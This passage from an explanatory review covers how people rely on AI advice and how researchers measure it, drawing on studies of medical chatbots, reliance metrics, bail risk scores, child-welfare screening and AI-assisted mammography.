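Replacing the participants with simulated patients, played by another language model, would have hidden much of the problem. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard. A company that tests a medical chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore miss serious failures that happen with real people.

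In *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, published by the vaccine alliance Gavi, one of the researchers says that studies of newer triage systems suggest the same problems remain. A more accurate model would help with inconsistent advice, but it still couldn't use a symptom that nobody mentioned.

The user's training probably matters as much. In the randomised trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model ranked the right diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without one. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of students with the model got the diagnosis right and none of the others did. Medical students know which details to report and can judge whether a suggested disease fits those details. The cases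 and scoring also differed between the two studies, so training may not fully explain the contrast in their results.

### Having the model ask

Doctors ask about symptoms because they don't expect patients to know which ones matter, but language models seldom ask users for missing details. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, a 2026 analysis of 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant, found that over half lacked critical information. Models asked for clarification in fewer than 11% of those cases, and larger models were not clearly better.

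Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, built a health assistant that asks for context before it answers. In a randomised, blinded comparison, people rated it more helpful and relevant than an ordinary assistant. Such ratings can be a poor guide to the quality of decisions, as the forcing experiments showed. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of clarifying questions, adds that designers should check how much reliance the questions encourage. Someone who has answered five sensible questions may reasonably expect good advice, even if the model makes a mistake.

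Asking questions addresses only the first of the two losses in the medical study. To reduce the second, the assistant could end by stating which condition best fits the symptoms and what level of care it requires, instead of leaving the person to choose from a list.

### Exchanging estimates until they agree

A more formal kind of conversation consists only of numbers. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, describe one that works as follows:

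1. The model gives its estimate, such as a 30% probability of disease.
2. The person replies with their own estimate.
3. The model updates its estimate, then the person does, and so on.
4. They stop when two successive estimates differ by no more than a chosen amount, ε (epsilon).

The guarantee requires both parties to be "conversation calibrated". For the doctor, this means that if the model gives 30% and she then replies 60%, then 60% of such patients turn out to be sick. The same must hold for every other pair of figures in every round, and the model must meet the matching condition.

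The proof uses the average squared error, which among those patients is 0.33 for the model's 30% and 0.24 for the doctor's 60%. The difference, 0.09, is the square of the gap between the two estimates. So every reply that differs from the previous estimate by more than ε lowers the average squared error by more than ε². The error can't fall below zero, so long disagreements must be rare.

Over enough cases, the two parties agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds in all but a share δ (delta) of them. Their final estimates in those cases also have a lower average squared error than either party's first estimate. But the person's "first" estimate comes after the model's, so this result does not compare the final estimates with those of an unaided person.

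The limit on the number of rounds is too high to be practical. Agreeing to within 10 percentage points in 90% of cases could take up to 1,000 rounds, though real conversations may end much sooner. In another version, the two parties exchange only recommended actions, such as "order a scan", until each rates the other's choice nearly as good as its own. The limit is then 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds when ε and δ are both 0.1, as before. This version also suits doctors who don't think in percentages.

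The main weakness is the assumption that the person is conversation calibrated. Collina and colleagues provide an algorithm that makes any model approximately conversation calibrated, whoever it is paired with, but nothing ensures that the person is. The radiologists' correlation neglect, for example, is the kind of error that would violate the assumption. With enough past cases, a hospital could replace each of the person's replies with the frequency of disease that followed similar exchanges, though it would need a lot of data for later rounds.

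Agreement also doesn't mean that the person and the model have combined all their information. In the earlier example of predicting whether two random bits differ, suppose the person sees one bit and the model has the other as input. Both give a 50% chance that the bits differ, so they agree at once, although the two bits together would determine the answer.

*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition that rules out such cases. Whenever the two parties' combined information would predict better than a constant guess, at least one party's information must do so alone, even if only slightly. If both parties also meet a stronger version of conversation calibration, their estimates become at least as accurate as the best rule from a chosen class, such as linear formulas, applied to all the information. The earlier valuer and Model Y example meets the condition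 because the information each has about a house is useful alone. A diagnosis that depends on an unusual combination of a symptom and a scan might not meet it.

### Setting limits on harm and missed help

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, drop the goal of agreement and make no assumptions about how the person behaves. In each round, the person gives a list of possible answers and the AI responds with its own list, and both can add messages. The person decides when to stop. The user sets limits on how often two kinds of failure may happen:

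- **Harm:** in some round, the person's list contains the right answer but the AI's list leaves it out.
- **Missed help:** at the end, neither list contains the right answer.

Users can define both failures differently, for instance by counting harm only if the person kept the right answer for two rounds.

The AI builds its lists much like conformal prediction does, but it uses one threshold for answers on the person's list and another for all other answers. The method adjusts both thresholds once the right answer is known. Suppose the limit on harm is 5% and the step size is 0.1. The first threshold rises by 0.095 after a case with harm, which makes the AI keep more of the person's answers, and falls by 0.005 after a case without harm. These changes balance when harm happens in one case out of 20.

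With these settings, the method guarantees that harm happens in at most 6.1% of the first 1,000 cases, but the rate could be as high as 16% after 100 cases. These percentages are of all cases, so if the person lists the right answer in only half of them, a 5% limit allows harm in 10% of the cases where harm is possible. The method needs the right answer after every case, and it can meet strict limits by making the AI's lists very long.

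In an experiment, 50 people counted shapes in pictures they saw for one second, gave a range of three numbers, and revised it after seeing the AI's list. In the group with a 5% limit on harm, people whose first range included the right answer dropped it 5.1% of the time when the AI listed it and 35.3% when it didn't. In a group with a 30% limit, people whose first range missed the right answer added it 35.8% of the time when the AI listed it and 6.4% when it didn't. The AI probably made more mistakes on harder pictures, which would exaggerate both gaps. People also dropped right answers more often under the looser limit, and this is better evidence because the researchers assigned the limits at random. All the groups used some version of the method, so the experiment doesn't show whether it leads to better decisions than an ordinary conversation.

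## Measuring reliance and joint performance

A full test of a design needs four results on comparable cases: the person alone, the model alone, the person with the model, and a computed best combination of the two.

To see how the computed combination works, suppose the earlier 100 yes-or-no cases are scans, some clear and some blurred. The person and the model disagree on 30 of the 100 scans.

| Disagreements | Model right | Person right |
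|---|---|---|
| 18 clear scans | 16 | 2 |
| 12 blurred scans | 4 | 8 |

Someone who knew these counts would follow the model on clear scans and the person on blurred ones, which would settle 24 of the 30 disagreements correctly and give an overall score of 84. Scoring 90 would require knowing who is right in each disagreement, and nothing visible in these scans shows that.

| Result | Score | What remains unknown without it |
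|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 70 | Whether the advice helped, and which mistakes the person would have made anyway |
| Model alone | 80 | Whether the person adds anything to the model |
| Person with the model | 79 | How people really use the advice |
| Computed best combination | 84 | Whether a better design could raise the score much |

Researchers often omit the model's performance on its own, as in most of the generative AI experiments described earlier. Without the computed combination, they may blame a display for a failure that no display could have prevented. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) computed this combination for Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews. The combination was barely better than the AI alone because people's own answers added so little. The experiment could show whether explanations made people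 more accurate, but it left little room for complementarity.

### Rates of reliance

The four scores measure how well a design works, and rates of reliance help explain why. In the earlier example, the two users who scored 81 and 79 both adopt the model's answer in 15 of the 20 cases where only the model is right. In the 10 cases where only the person is right, the first user keeps their own answer in 6 and the second in 4.

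| Measure | What it counts | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the model's, out of 100 | 89% | 91% |
| Over-reliance rate | Own right answers given up for wrong advice, out of 10 | 40% | 60% |
| Under-reliance rate | Own wrong answers kept despite right advice, out of 20 | 25% | 25% |
| Relative AI reliance | Own wrong answers corrected after right advice, out of 20 | 75% | 75% |
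| Relative self-reliance | Own right answers kept despite wrong advice, out of 10 | 60% | 40% |
| Accuracy | Right final answers, out of 100 | 81% | 79% |

Schemmer and co-authors proposed the two "relative" rates in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates the definitions. These rates are the shares *a* and *b* from the earlier example. With yes-or-no answers, they contain the same information as the under-reliance and over-reliance rates.

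Published rates are hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. The first user over-relied in 40% of the cases where only the person was right, or 13% of all disagreements. The rate is 70% if the researcher counts every wrong answer that matches wrong advice, including the 10 that the person would have got wrong alone. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used this last approach and ten used Schemmer's. In the quiz tournament, Gor and colleagues put under-reliance at 3.9% overall and at 64.5% when one of the two agents had backed the team's wrong answer. Readers can't tell how much worse the second situation is unless they know what total each percentage is based on.

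Both of Schemmer's rates are necessary. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included examples had higher relative AI reliance than people with other explanations, but lower relative self-reliance than people with no explanations. A researcher who reported only relative AI reliance would have called the examples a success. Averaging the rates doesn't work either, because they apply to different numbers of cases. If the first user's rates were swapped, to 60% and 75%, the average would be the same but the score would fall from 81 to 79.5, below the model's score alone.

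A combined score for "appropriate reliance" can also rise just because people follow more advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, adding explanations raised this score by 2.1 points with one display and 3.8 with another. But the advice was right three times out of four, and the explanations increased acceptance of right and wrong advice by similar amounts.

For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight on advice described earlier. The measure is unstable when the first guess is close to the advice. If someone first guesses $200,000 and the advice is $201,000, raising the guess by $3,000 gives a weight of 3.

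The right weight on the model's estimate depends on how accurate the person and the model are. If their errors are unrelated and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the right weight is the person's average squared error divided by the sum of both average squared errors. With typical errors of $40,000 for the person and $20,000 for the model, the right weight is 0.8, so a measured weight of 0.5 would be too low. If the two errors were swapped, the right weight would be 0.2, and a measured weight of 0.5 would be too high.

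Raees and Papangelis's appendix is an unreliable source for these formulas. It swaps the numerator and denominator in the weight of advice, and its formula for relative self-reliance always equals 1.

### Equal agreement, unequal accuracy

The second user in the table agrees with the model more often than the first but is less accurate. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024) work out how much accuracy can vary among people who agree with a model equally often. Suppose a model is right in 7 of 10 yes-or-no cases, and two people each follow it in 7. One follows it in the seven cases where it is right, overrules it in the other three, and scores 100%. The other follows all three wrong answers and four right ones, overrules the remaining three right ones, and scores 40%. Someone who chose at random which seven to follow would average 58%.

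The agreement rate limits how accurate a person using a model can be. If the model is right in 90 of 100 cases, a person who overrules it more than 20 times can't beat it, because at most 10 of those changes can correct a mistake and more than 10 must replace a right answer with a wrong one. The more accurate the model, the less often a person can overrule it and still beat it.

You can calculate how often people were right to overrule a model from its accuracy, how often they agreed with it, and their final accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues did this for an experiment by Liu and co-authors, in which the model was right 67.4% of the time. People shown static explanations followed it in 86% of cases and scored 61.5%. Out of every 100 cases, they overruled it rightly in about 4 and wrongly in about 10. If they had picked those 14 cases at random, they would have been right in about 4.6 of them,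 so they apparently could not spot the model's mistakes.

### Splitting the loss

The second user has two possible problems. They may adopt the model's answer too often or too rarely overall, or they may adopt it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues measure each problem by the points it costs. Their "reliance level" is how often someone adopts the model's answer when the two disagree. The calculation for the second user takes four steps:

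1. Find the best possible score. It is 84, which requires following the model on the 18 clear scans, a reliance level of 60%.
2. Find the user's own reliance level. They adopted the model's answer in 21 of the 30 disagreements, or 70%.
3. Find the best score at that level. A perfect reasoner who had to follow the model 21 times would choose the 18 clear scans and 3 blurred ones. On average, they would be right on 16 of the clear scans, 1 of those 3, and 6 of the 9 blurred scans left to the person. That makes 23 disagreements and a score of 83.
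4. Compare the scores. The wrong overall rate costs 84 − 83 = 1 point, which is the reliance loss. Choosing the wrong cases costs 83 − 79 = 4 points, which is the discrimination loss.

To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the best combination's gain over the model alone, which is four points here. The reliance loss is 25% of that gain and the discrimination loss is 100%.

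The split explains how this user can score below the model while already following it more than a perfect reasoner would. Telling them to trust the model less would gain about one point at most. Marking the blurred scans on the screen could gain more, because the user needs to know where the model is weak. Measuring losses in points also keeps a harmless reliance rate from looking like a problem. For example, if the person and the model were equally likely to be right whenever they disagreed, any reliance rate would give the same score.

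Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations didn't help people answer law school admission questions because people relied too much on the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

That finding depends partly on how Guo and colleagues estimated the best score. When every case is a unique text, a program can't calculate how often the model is right on cases just like it. Their main analysis assumes a perfect reasoner would have known each case's recorded outcome. In the scan example, this would raise the best score from 84 to 90 and the discrimination loss from 4 points to 10, while the reliance loss would stay at 1. Guo and colleagues also used a cautious method that groups similar cases and checks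 the result on held-out data. It supported the same conclusions, so the direction of the finding is more reliable than its size.

People can also follow advice far too rarely. In the 10 datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, the AI was right in about 62% of its disagreements with people, but their figures imply that people adopted its answer in only 29% of those disagreements. They also separated people's willingness to follow advice from their ability to judge it, and found both inadequate. A designer should therefore measure the loss from each before deciding whether to encourage or discourage trust.

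### Recurring faults in experiments

All these calculations assume that participants knew what the perfect reasoner knows, including how common each outcome is and how bad each mistake is. Suppose a disease affects 10% of a doctor's usual patients but half of those in an experiment. Evidence that favours disease by 3 to 1 then implies a 75% chance of disease in the experiment, but a doctor who assumes the usual rate will say 25%. The researcher would conclude that the doctor reasoned poorly, when the doctor just didn't know the rate. The researcher could reach the same wrong conclusion if the doctor treats a missed disease as ten times worse than a false alarm but the researcher counts them equally. Researchers can prevent both problems by stating the rate and paying participants according to the scoring rule.

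Errors in the answer key do more damage as models improve. Suppose a model is right in 95% of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and the key is independently wrong in 5%. The model will appear to make 95 mistakes, but the key will be wrong in half of those cases. A person who rightly accepts the model's answer in them will count as over-reliant. The faulty answers in the fact-checking data show that this risk is real. Experts should recheck a sample of the cases where the model and the key agree as well as those where they differ, because correcting only the disputes would favour the model. An accurate key can still record the wrong thing, such as the cost of care in the earlier hospital example.

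The order of tasks can distort results in two ways. People improve with practice, so if everyone works alone first and with the model second, the model will seem more helpful than it is. Researchers can avoid this by randomising who starts with the model. People may also stick to an answer they have already given. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review asked for an answer before the advice, because most reliance measures require one. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on rearrest by Fogliato and co-authors, in which only some people answered first. Those people had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss. A hospital that plans to show predictions immediately should therefore measure accuracy with predictions shown immediately, and estimate reliance rates with a separate group that answers first.

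Small experiments can show complementarity by chance. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that someone who follows a 70% accurate model in 7 of 10 cases, chosen at random, and overrules it in the rest has an 18.3% chance of beating it. If they follow it in 9 cases, the chance is 30%. Detecting a small real gain requires a large sample. If a user overrules the model rightly in 6 of every 100 cases and wrongly in 5, they beat it by one percentage point. By a standard calculation, an experiment would need about 8,600 independent decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if the same people or cases appeared repeatedly.

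Asking people how much they trust a model is a poor substitute for recording what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI explained only 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with it. Agreement is a poor guide to accuracy, so stated trust is an even weaker one. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review collected such ratings, though all of them also measured behaviour.

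Raees and Papangelis also found that 13 of the experiments measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance. But under-reliance was the more common problem in Berger and colleagues' datasets and in the clinical studies described earlier.

### Reliance in open-ended work

These rates assume that a person accepts or rejects a single piece of advice, so they don't fit a programmer who asks an AI for a plan, rewrites half its code and has it check the rest. *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how much of the work a person handed over. Software records the screen and keystrokes and divides the work into *n* steps. It then replaces each AI-assisted step with the steps an average person would have needed without AI, which gives a longer list of *m* steps. The offloading score is (*m* − *n*) / *m*. A task that took 11 steps with AI and would have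 taken 20 without it scores 0.45.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested the score on 40 experienced developers who built web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research had found that people rely on tools more under time pressure, so a valid measure should be higher in the one-hour group.

| Measure | One hour | Four hours | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
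| Offloading score | 0.451 | 0.308 | 0.018 |
| Share of AI-written code kept | 0.152 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
| Self-reported mental load | 3.63 | 3.56 | 0.881 |

The score distinguished the groups, and self-reported load clearly didn't. The evidence that the score is better than counting the AI's code is weaker, because the code count also differed in the expected direction and each group had only 20 people. The score counts all steps equally and compares everyone with an average person, so it could overstate how much effort an expert saved.

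Developers with higher scores generally understood their finished code less well, but some with fairly high scores, who had used the AI to learn about unfamiliar parts of the task, understood it thoroughly. An organisation therefore has to pair the score with an outcome it cares about, such as whether the developer can explain or repair the code later.

### Is complementarity the right target?

Even an accurate measurement of complementarity may be a poor guide to which design to choose. As described earlier, complementarity is relative, is known only afterwards and does not account for cost. Ferrario and colleagues point out that it also ignores fairness. Suppose 80 of the 100 patients belong to a majority group and 20 to a minority, and the model alone is right for 80% of each. When a doctor uses the model, the number of right answers rises from 64 to 67 in the majority and falls from 16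 to 14 in the minority. The pair achieves complementarity with 81 right answers, up from 80, but accuracy for the minority drops from 80% to 70%.

Ferrario and colleagues would treat complementarity as evidence that a human-AI pair is reliable, rather than as the sole target. They start from reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A patient can't check whether a diagnosis is right, but can reasonably accept it if the doctor and model together form a reliable process. One sign of reliability is a record of the pair outperforming both the doctor alone and the model alone. Other signs include testing on outside data, a sensible choice of what to predict, results for each group of patients, trained users, and monitoring after updates.

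On this view, complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. A doctor who always follows a perfect model is using a reliable process, even though the two together cannot outperform the model. A poor model and a poor decision-maker can do better together than either does alone and still be unreliable. Ferrario and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to require complementarity.

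They handle cost with a simple formula:

net gain = reduction in loss − λ × cost

The reduction is measured against the better of the person and the model, and λ (lambda) is the smallest reduction that would justify using one unit of a resource, such as a minute of a doctor's time. Suppose a hospital would use up to 240 minutes of a doctor's time to prevent one more mistake, so λ is 1/240 per minute. The first user prevents one more mistake per 100 cases than the model alone. At two minutes per case, the net gain per 100 cases is 1 − 200/240, or about 0.17 mistakes, so the doctor's time is well used. At five minutes per case, it is 1 − 500/240, or about −1.1, and the hospital should look for an arrangement that takes less of the doctor's time.

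This reply answers the objection about cost if an organisation can agree on λ. It only partly answers the objection about timing, because a past record is good evidence only while the model, users and patients stay much the same. The list of other signs has no weights, so two regulators could examine the same evidence and disagree about whether a process is reliable enough.

A hospital choosing between designs could compare them directly on total harm, including the cost of staff time, and reject any design that leaves a group of patients worse off. It would still need all four results from the start of this section. If the law requires a doctor to make every decision, the hospital cannot use the model alone and should choose the best design that includes a doctor, even if no such design achieves complementarity.

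## Deploying the system and watching what happens

Once a system is in use, the four results from the previous section become harder to measure. Some mistakes are never discovered, the model's inputs can break, and users may care about more than accuracy. Adoption has also outpaced the evidence. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that monthly users of OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinicians' questions, rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. The study describes who uses the tool and what they ask, but not whether their patients do better.

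### When the decision hides the outcome

A court's records of misconduct cover only the people judges released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it can make a model look better or worse than it is.

Suppose a model gives 100 defendants the same low score and recommends releasing them all. The judge jails 20 of them because of something they said in court, which the model can't take into account. Ten of those 20 would have offended if released. The judge releases the other 80, and 12 of them (15%) offend. An analyst who applies that 15% to everyone will expect 15 offences if the court follows the model, but the true number is 22. The analyst will also credit the judge with preventing 3 offences instead of 10. If the judge had jailed people safer than average, the same assumption would have made the model look worse than it is.

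Differences between judges can help estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. *Man and Machine*, a review of risk scores in court (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), describes how Kleinberg and co-authors used this method in 2018. The court assigned cases at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The people whom only lenient judges released therefore showed what would have happened if strict judges had released some of the people they jailed. In simulations, an algorithm could reduce crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. Those figures assume that the algorithm replaces judges, so they don't show what happens when judges receive its advice and can ignore it.

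### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Dane County tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on a defendant's age and criminal history. The score leads to a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets someone go without paying. From 2017 to 2019, the judicial officer received the score in a randomly chosen half of first hearings.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed the first 1,891 cases. Decisions matched the recommendation 69.9% of the time when the judge hadn't seen it and 75.5% when the judge had, but the judge's error rate didn't change significantly.

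The researchers could estimate that change without knowing how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 hearings:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then misconduct | 150 | 145 |
| Signature bond, no misconduct | 600 | 595 |
| Cash bail, behaviour on a signature bond unknown | 250 | 260 |

Because hearings got the score at random, both halves should contain about the same number of people, *N*, who would behave well on a signature bond. Needless bail affects *N* − 600 people in the half without the score and *N* − 595 in the half with it, a rise of five. Missed risks fall by five, so the total number of errors stays the same, whatever *N* is.

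The score never decided a case alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for the outcomes if it had. The range is narrow if there were few cases in which the score recommended a signature bond and the judge chose cash bail. The researchers found that the score alone would have imposed needless bail more often than the judge did, as would Llama 3, a language model that they gave the same facts.

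The score's threshold accounts for at least part of that result. A score can rank people well and still recommend bail too often if its threshold is too low. This score recommended cash bail in 36.5% of the cases that the judge decided without seeing it, while the judge imposed cash bail in 25.2%.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results, which agree with the early ones. Among people with the second-highest score for new crimes, 45% got a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it wasn't. Yet 28% of all defendants in the group with scores committed a new offence, against 27% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities didn't differ significantly either. An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation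 of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), had found signs that the score led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for high-risk men, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant gain in accuracy for either sex.

Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. The score separated risky defendants from safe ones poorly, since people with very different scores missed court at similar rates. Bail also seems to have changed the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If so, even a perfect forecast could have improved the outcome in at most one case in twenty. Similarly, before a hospital buys a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate, it should ask whether any treatment would prevent the deterioration.

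### What judges' overrides add

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, where every judge saw a risk score. They overrode the algorithm in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and in 54% of those where it recommended detention.

A judge may override an algorithm because she predicts differently or because she prefers to release more people. To separate these reasons, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared those 80 with the 80 who had the lowest risk scores. The better predictor is the one whose group commits less misconduct.

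The judge will have jailed some of those 80 people, so the selective labels problem comes up again. To address it, the researchers took everyone below a given score and plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released. Suppose judges who release 80% of this group see 12% misconduct and judges who release 90% see 13%. Extending the line to 100% gives an estimate of 14% for the whole group.

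At the judges' own release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random, but that figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

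In this city, 15.9% of released defendants committed misconduct. Angelova and colleagues conclude that releasing everyone would have lowered this rate, to an estimated 14.7%. But the number of cases would have risen. Judges released 83% of defendants, so there were about 132 cases per 1,000 defendants, and there would have been about 147 if they had released everyone.

The best judges seem to have made better use of private information. They didn't override the algorithm more often than the others or have more experience. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and detained more low-risk people after hearing about an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Skill also lasted, as a judge whose estimated misconduct rate was one point above the algorithm's in the first half of the period was, on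 average, 0.69 points above it in the second half. A court could therefore give more discretion to judges with good records, though the estimates for most individual judges in this study were too imprecise for that.

The study of city judges compares judges who had the algorithm's advice with the algorithm alone, so it tests complementarity but can't show whether the advice helped them. The Wisconsin trial measures the effect of advice directly but can only put limits on how the score alone would have done. The two studies also tested different scores on different judges, so it isn't a contradiction that a Wisconsin judge imposed less needless bail than the score would have, while the city judges mostly predicted worse than their algorithm.

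Judges also follow advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which some bail cases came with an explicit recommendation and others didn't. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, perhaps because judges expected less blame if a released defendant offended. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, then returned to their usual rate. Misconduct hardly changed. A rise in agreement with a model may therefore mean that people fear blame more.

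Weaker study designs have given more hopeful results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which risk assessment was associated with less incarceration and slightly less reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. A court that adopts a risk score often changes other policies at the same time, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the score from the effects of those changes.

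### Child protection

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers at a child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016, a tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault set some of the tool's inputs to zero, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and checked how workers had handled the wrong ones.

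When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the families whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. The highest-risk families got a "mandatory" label, which workers could overrule only with a supervisor's approval. Workers investigated 66% of the families with that label, but only 57% of those who had it by mistake.

The workers may not have noticed that any particular score was wrong. They had heard the phone call and could look up the family's correct records, so workers who paid little attention to the score would have shown much the same pattern. Their decisions did follow the correct scores more closely after the tool arrived, so they used it to some extent. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers kept access to the original records and had learned the job without a score. New staff who have always worked with a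 score might do worse.

Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those with underestimated scores later received services, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests the workers were right to investigate, although there is no such outcome for the families they did not investigate.

To study racial disparities in the same county, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared the workers' decisions with what the tool would have done alone (*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*).

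| Share of reported children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (calculated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The title of the original paper suggests that workers reduced a disparity, but they did so only in comparison with a policy the county never used, which was to follow the tool's recommendations every time. The actual disparity was almost the same before and after the county adopted the tool. Always following the tool would also have meant investigating more families in both groups, which accounts for some of the larger disparity under that policy.

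Stapleton and colleagues repeated their analysis because the county sent them corrected data. In the first analysis, the tool alone was accurate for 51.0% of children, and workers using the tool were accurate for 46.5%. In the second, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%. This reversed the conclusion about accuracy but not the one about disparities. An agency should expect small differences in accuracy to depend on choices such as which reports to exclude.

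The best evidence that such a tool can help comes from a randomised trial in another US county. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied teams of about five social workers who discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the team could look up a score predicting whether a child would enter foster care within two years. About 170 workers took part, whereas the early Wisconsin data came from one judge.

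Grimon and Mills measured the results with hospital records. The records cover children whether or not the agency investigated their families, which avoids the selective labels problem. They also don't depend on the agency's judgement of who was at risk. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score, although those teams investigated no more families overall.

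The teams investigated more of the children who later proved to be at risk of harm and fewer of those in better health but, strangely, didn't investigate more of the children with high scores. From the teams' notes, Grimon and Mills infer that the score saved the teams time searching through a family's history and left more time to discuss what had changed. That is plausible, but it is an after-the-fact explanation, and a different tool might not have the same effect.

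Disparities in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income were about half as large with the tool, but the reductions weren't statistically significant. Only 4% of the sample was Black, too few for a firm conclusion. Teams with the tool investigated fewer Black children who had low scores, and there was no detectable rise in harm.

Grimon and Mills also calculate that the teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone. The evidence for this complementarity is weaker than the evidence that the tool helped, because no family's case in the trial was decided by the score alone.

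### Hospitals and clinics

MASAI, the largest medical trial of dividing work between people and an AI, included about 106,000 women in Sweden. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI scored each mammogram first, then one radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores and two read those with the highest. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The group with AI needed 44% fewer readings.

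A breast cancer that screening misses often appears before the next appointment, and is then called an interval cancer. Sweden can count these cancers in both groups, including among women whom the radiologists had cleared. In the final results, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2026, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that the rate with AI was not more than 20% higher, and it did, but it did not show that the rate was lower.

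Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. These results are a strong reason for a screening programme short of radiologists to adopt AI in this way. But the trial tested the AI's marks and risk scores together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the gain. It also had no group in which the AI decided alone.

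Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya, uses a warning system called AI Consult. A language model reads the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green light if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a possible danger to the patient. The clinician must look at a red warning but can reject it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the system over 39,849 visits. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the system.

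Access to the software alone wasn't enough to help clinicians. At first, clinicians left a red warning unresolved at the end of more than a third of visits. After Penda added coaching and reminders, this fell to about a fifth. The reviewers judged care from the written record, so part of the improvement they found could reflect better notes rather than better care. Patients reported little difference. At follow-up, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the system said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, and this difference could be due to chance.

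In a 2026 trial called ALLIANCE, AI made physicians faster at diagnosis but no more accurate. According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026), which summarises a preprint by Kremer, Schlicker and co-authors, 82 physicians at seven hospitals diagnosed complex rheumatology cases. Each first answered unaided and then used either a certified AI system called Prof. Valmed or ordinary search tools.

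| | AI system | Ordinary search tools |
|---|---|---|
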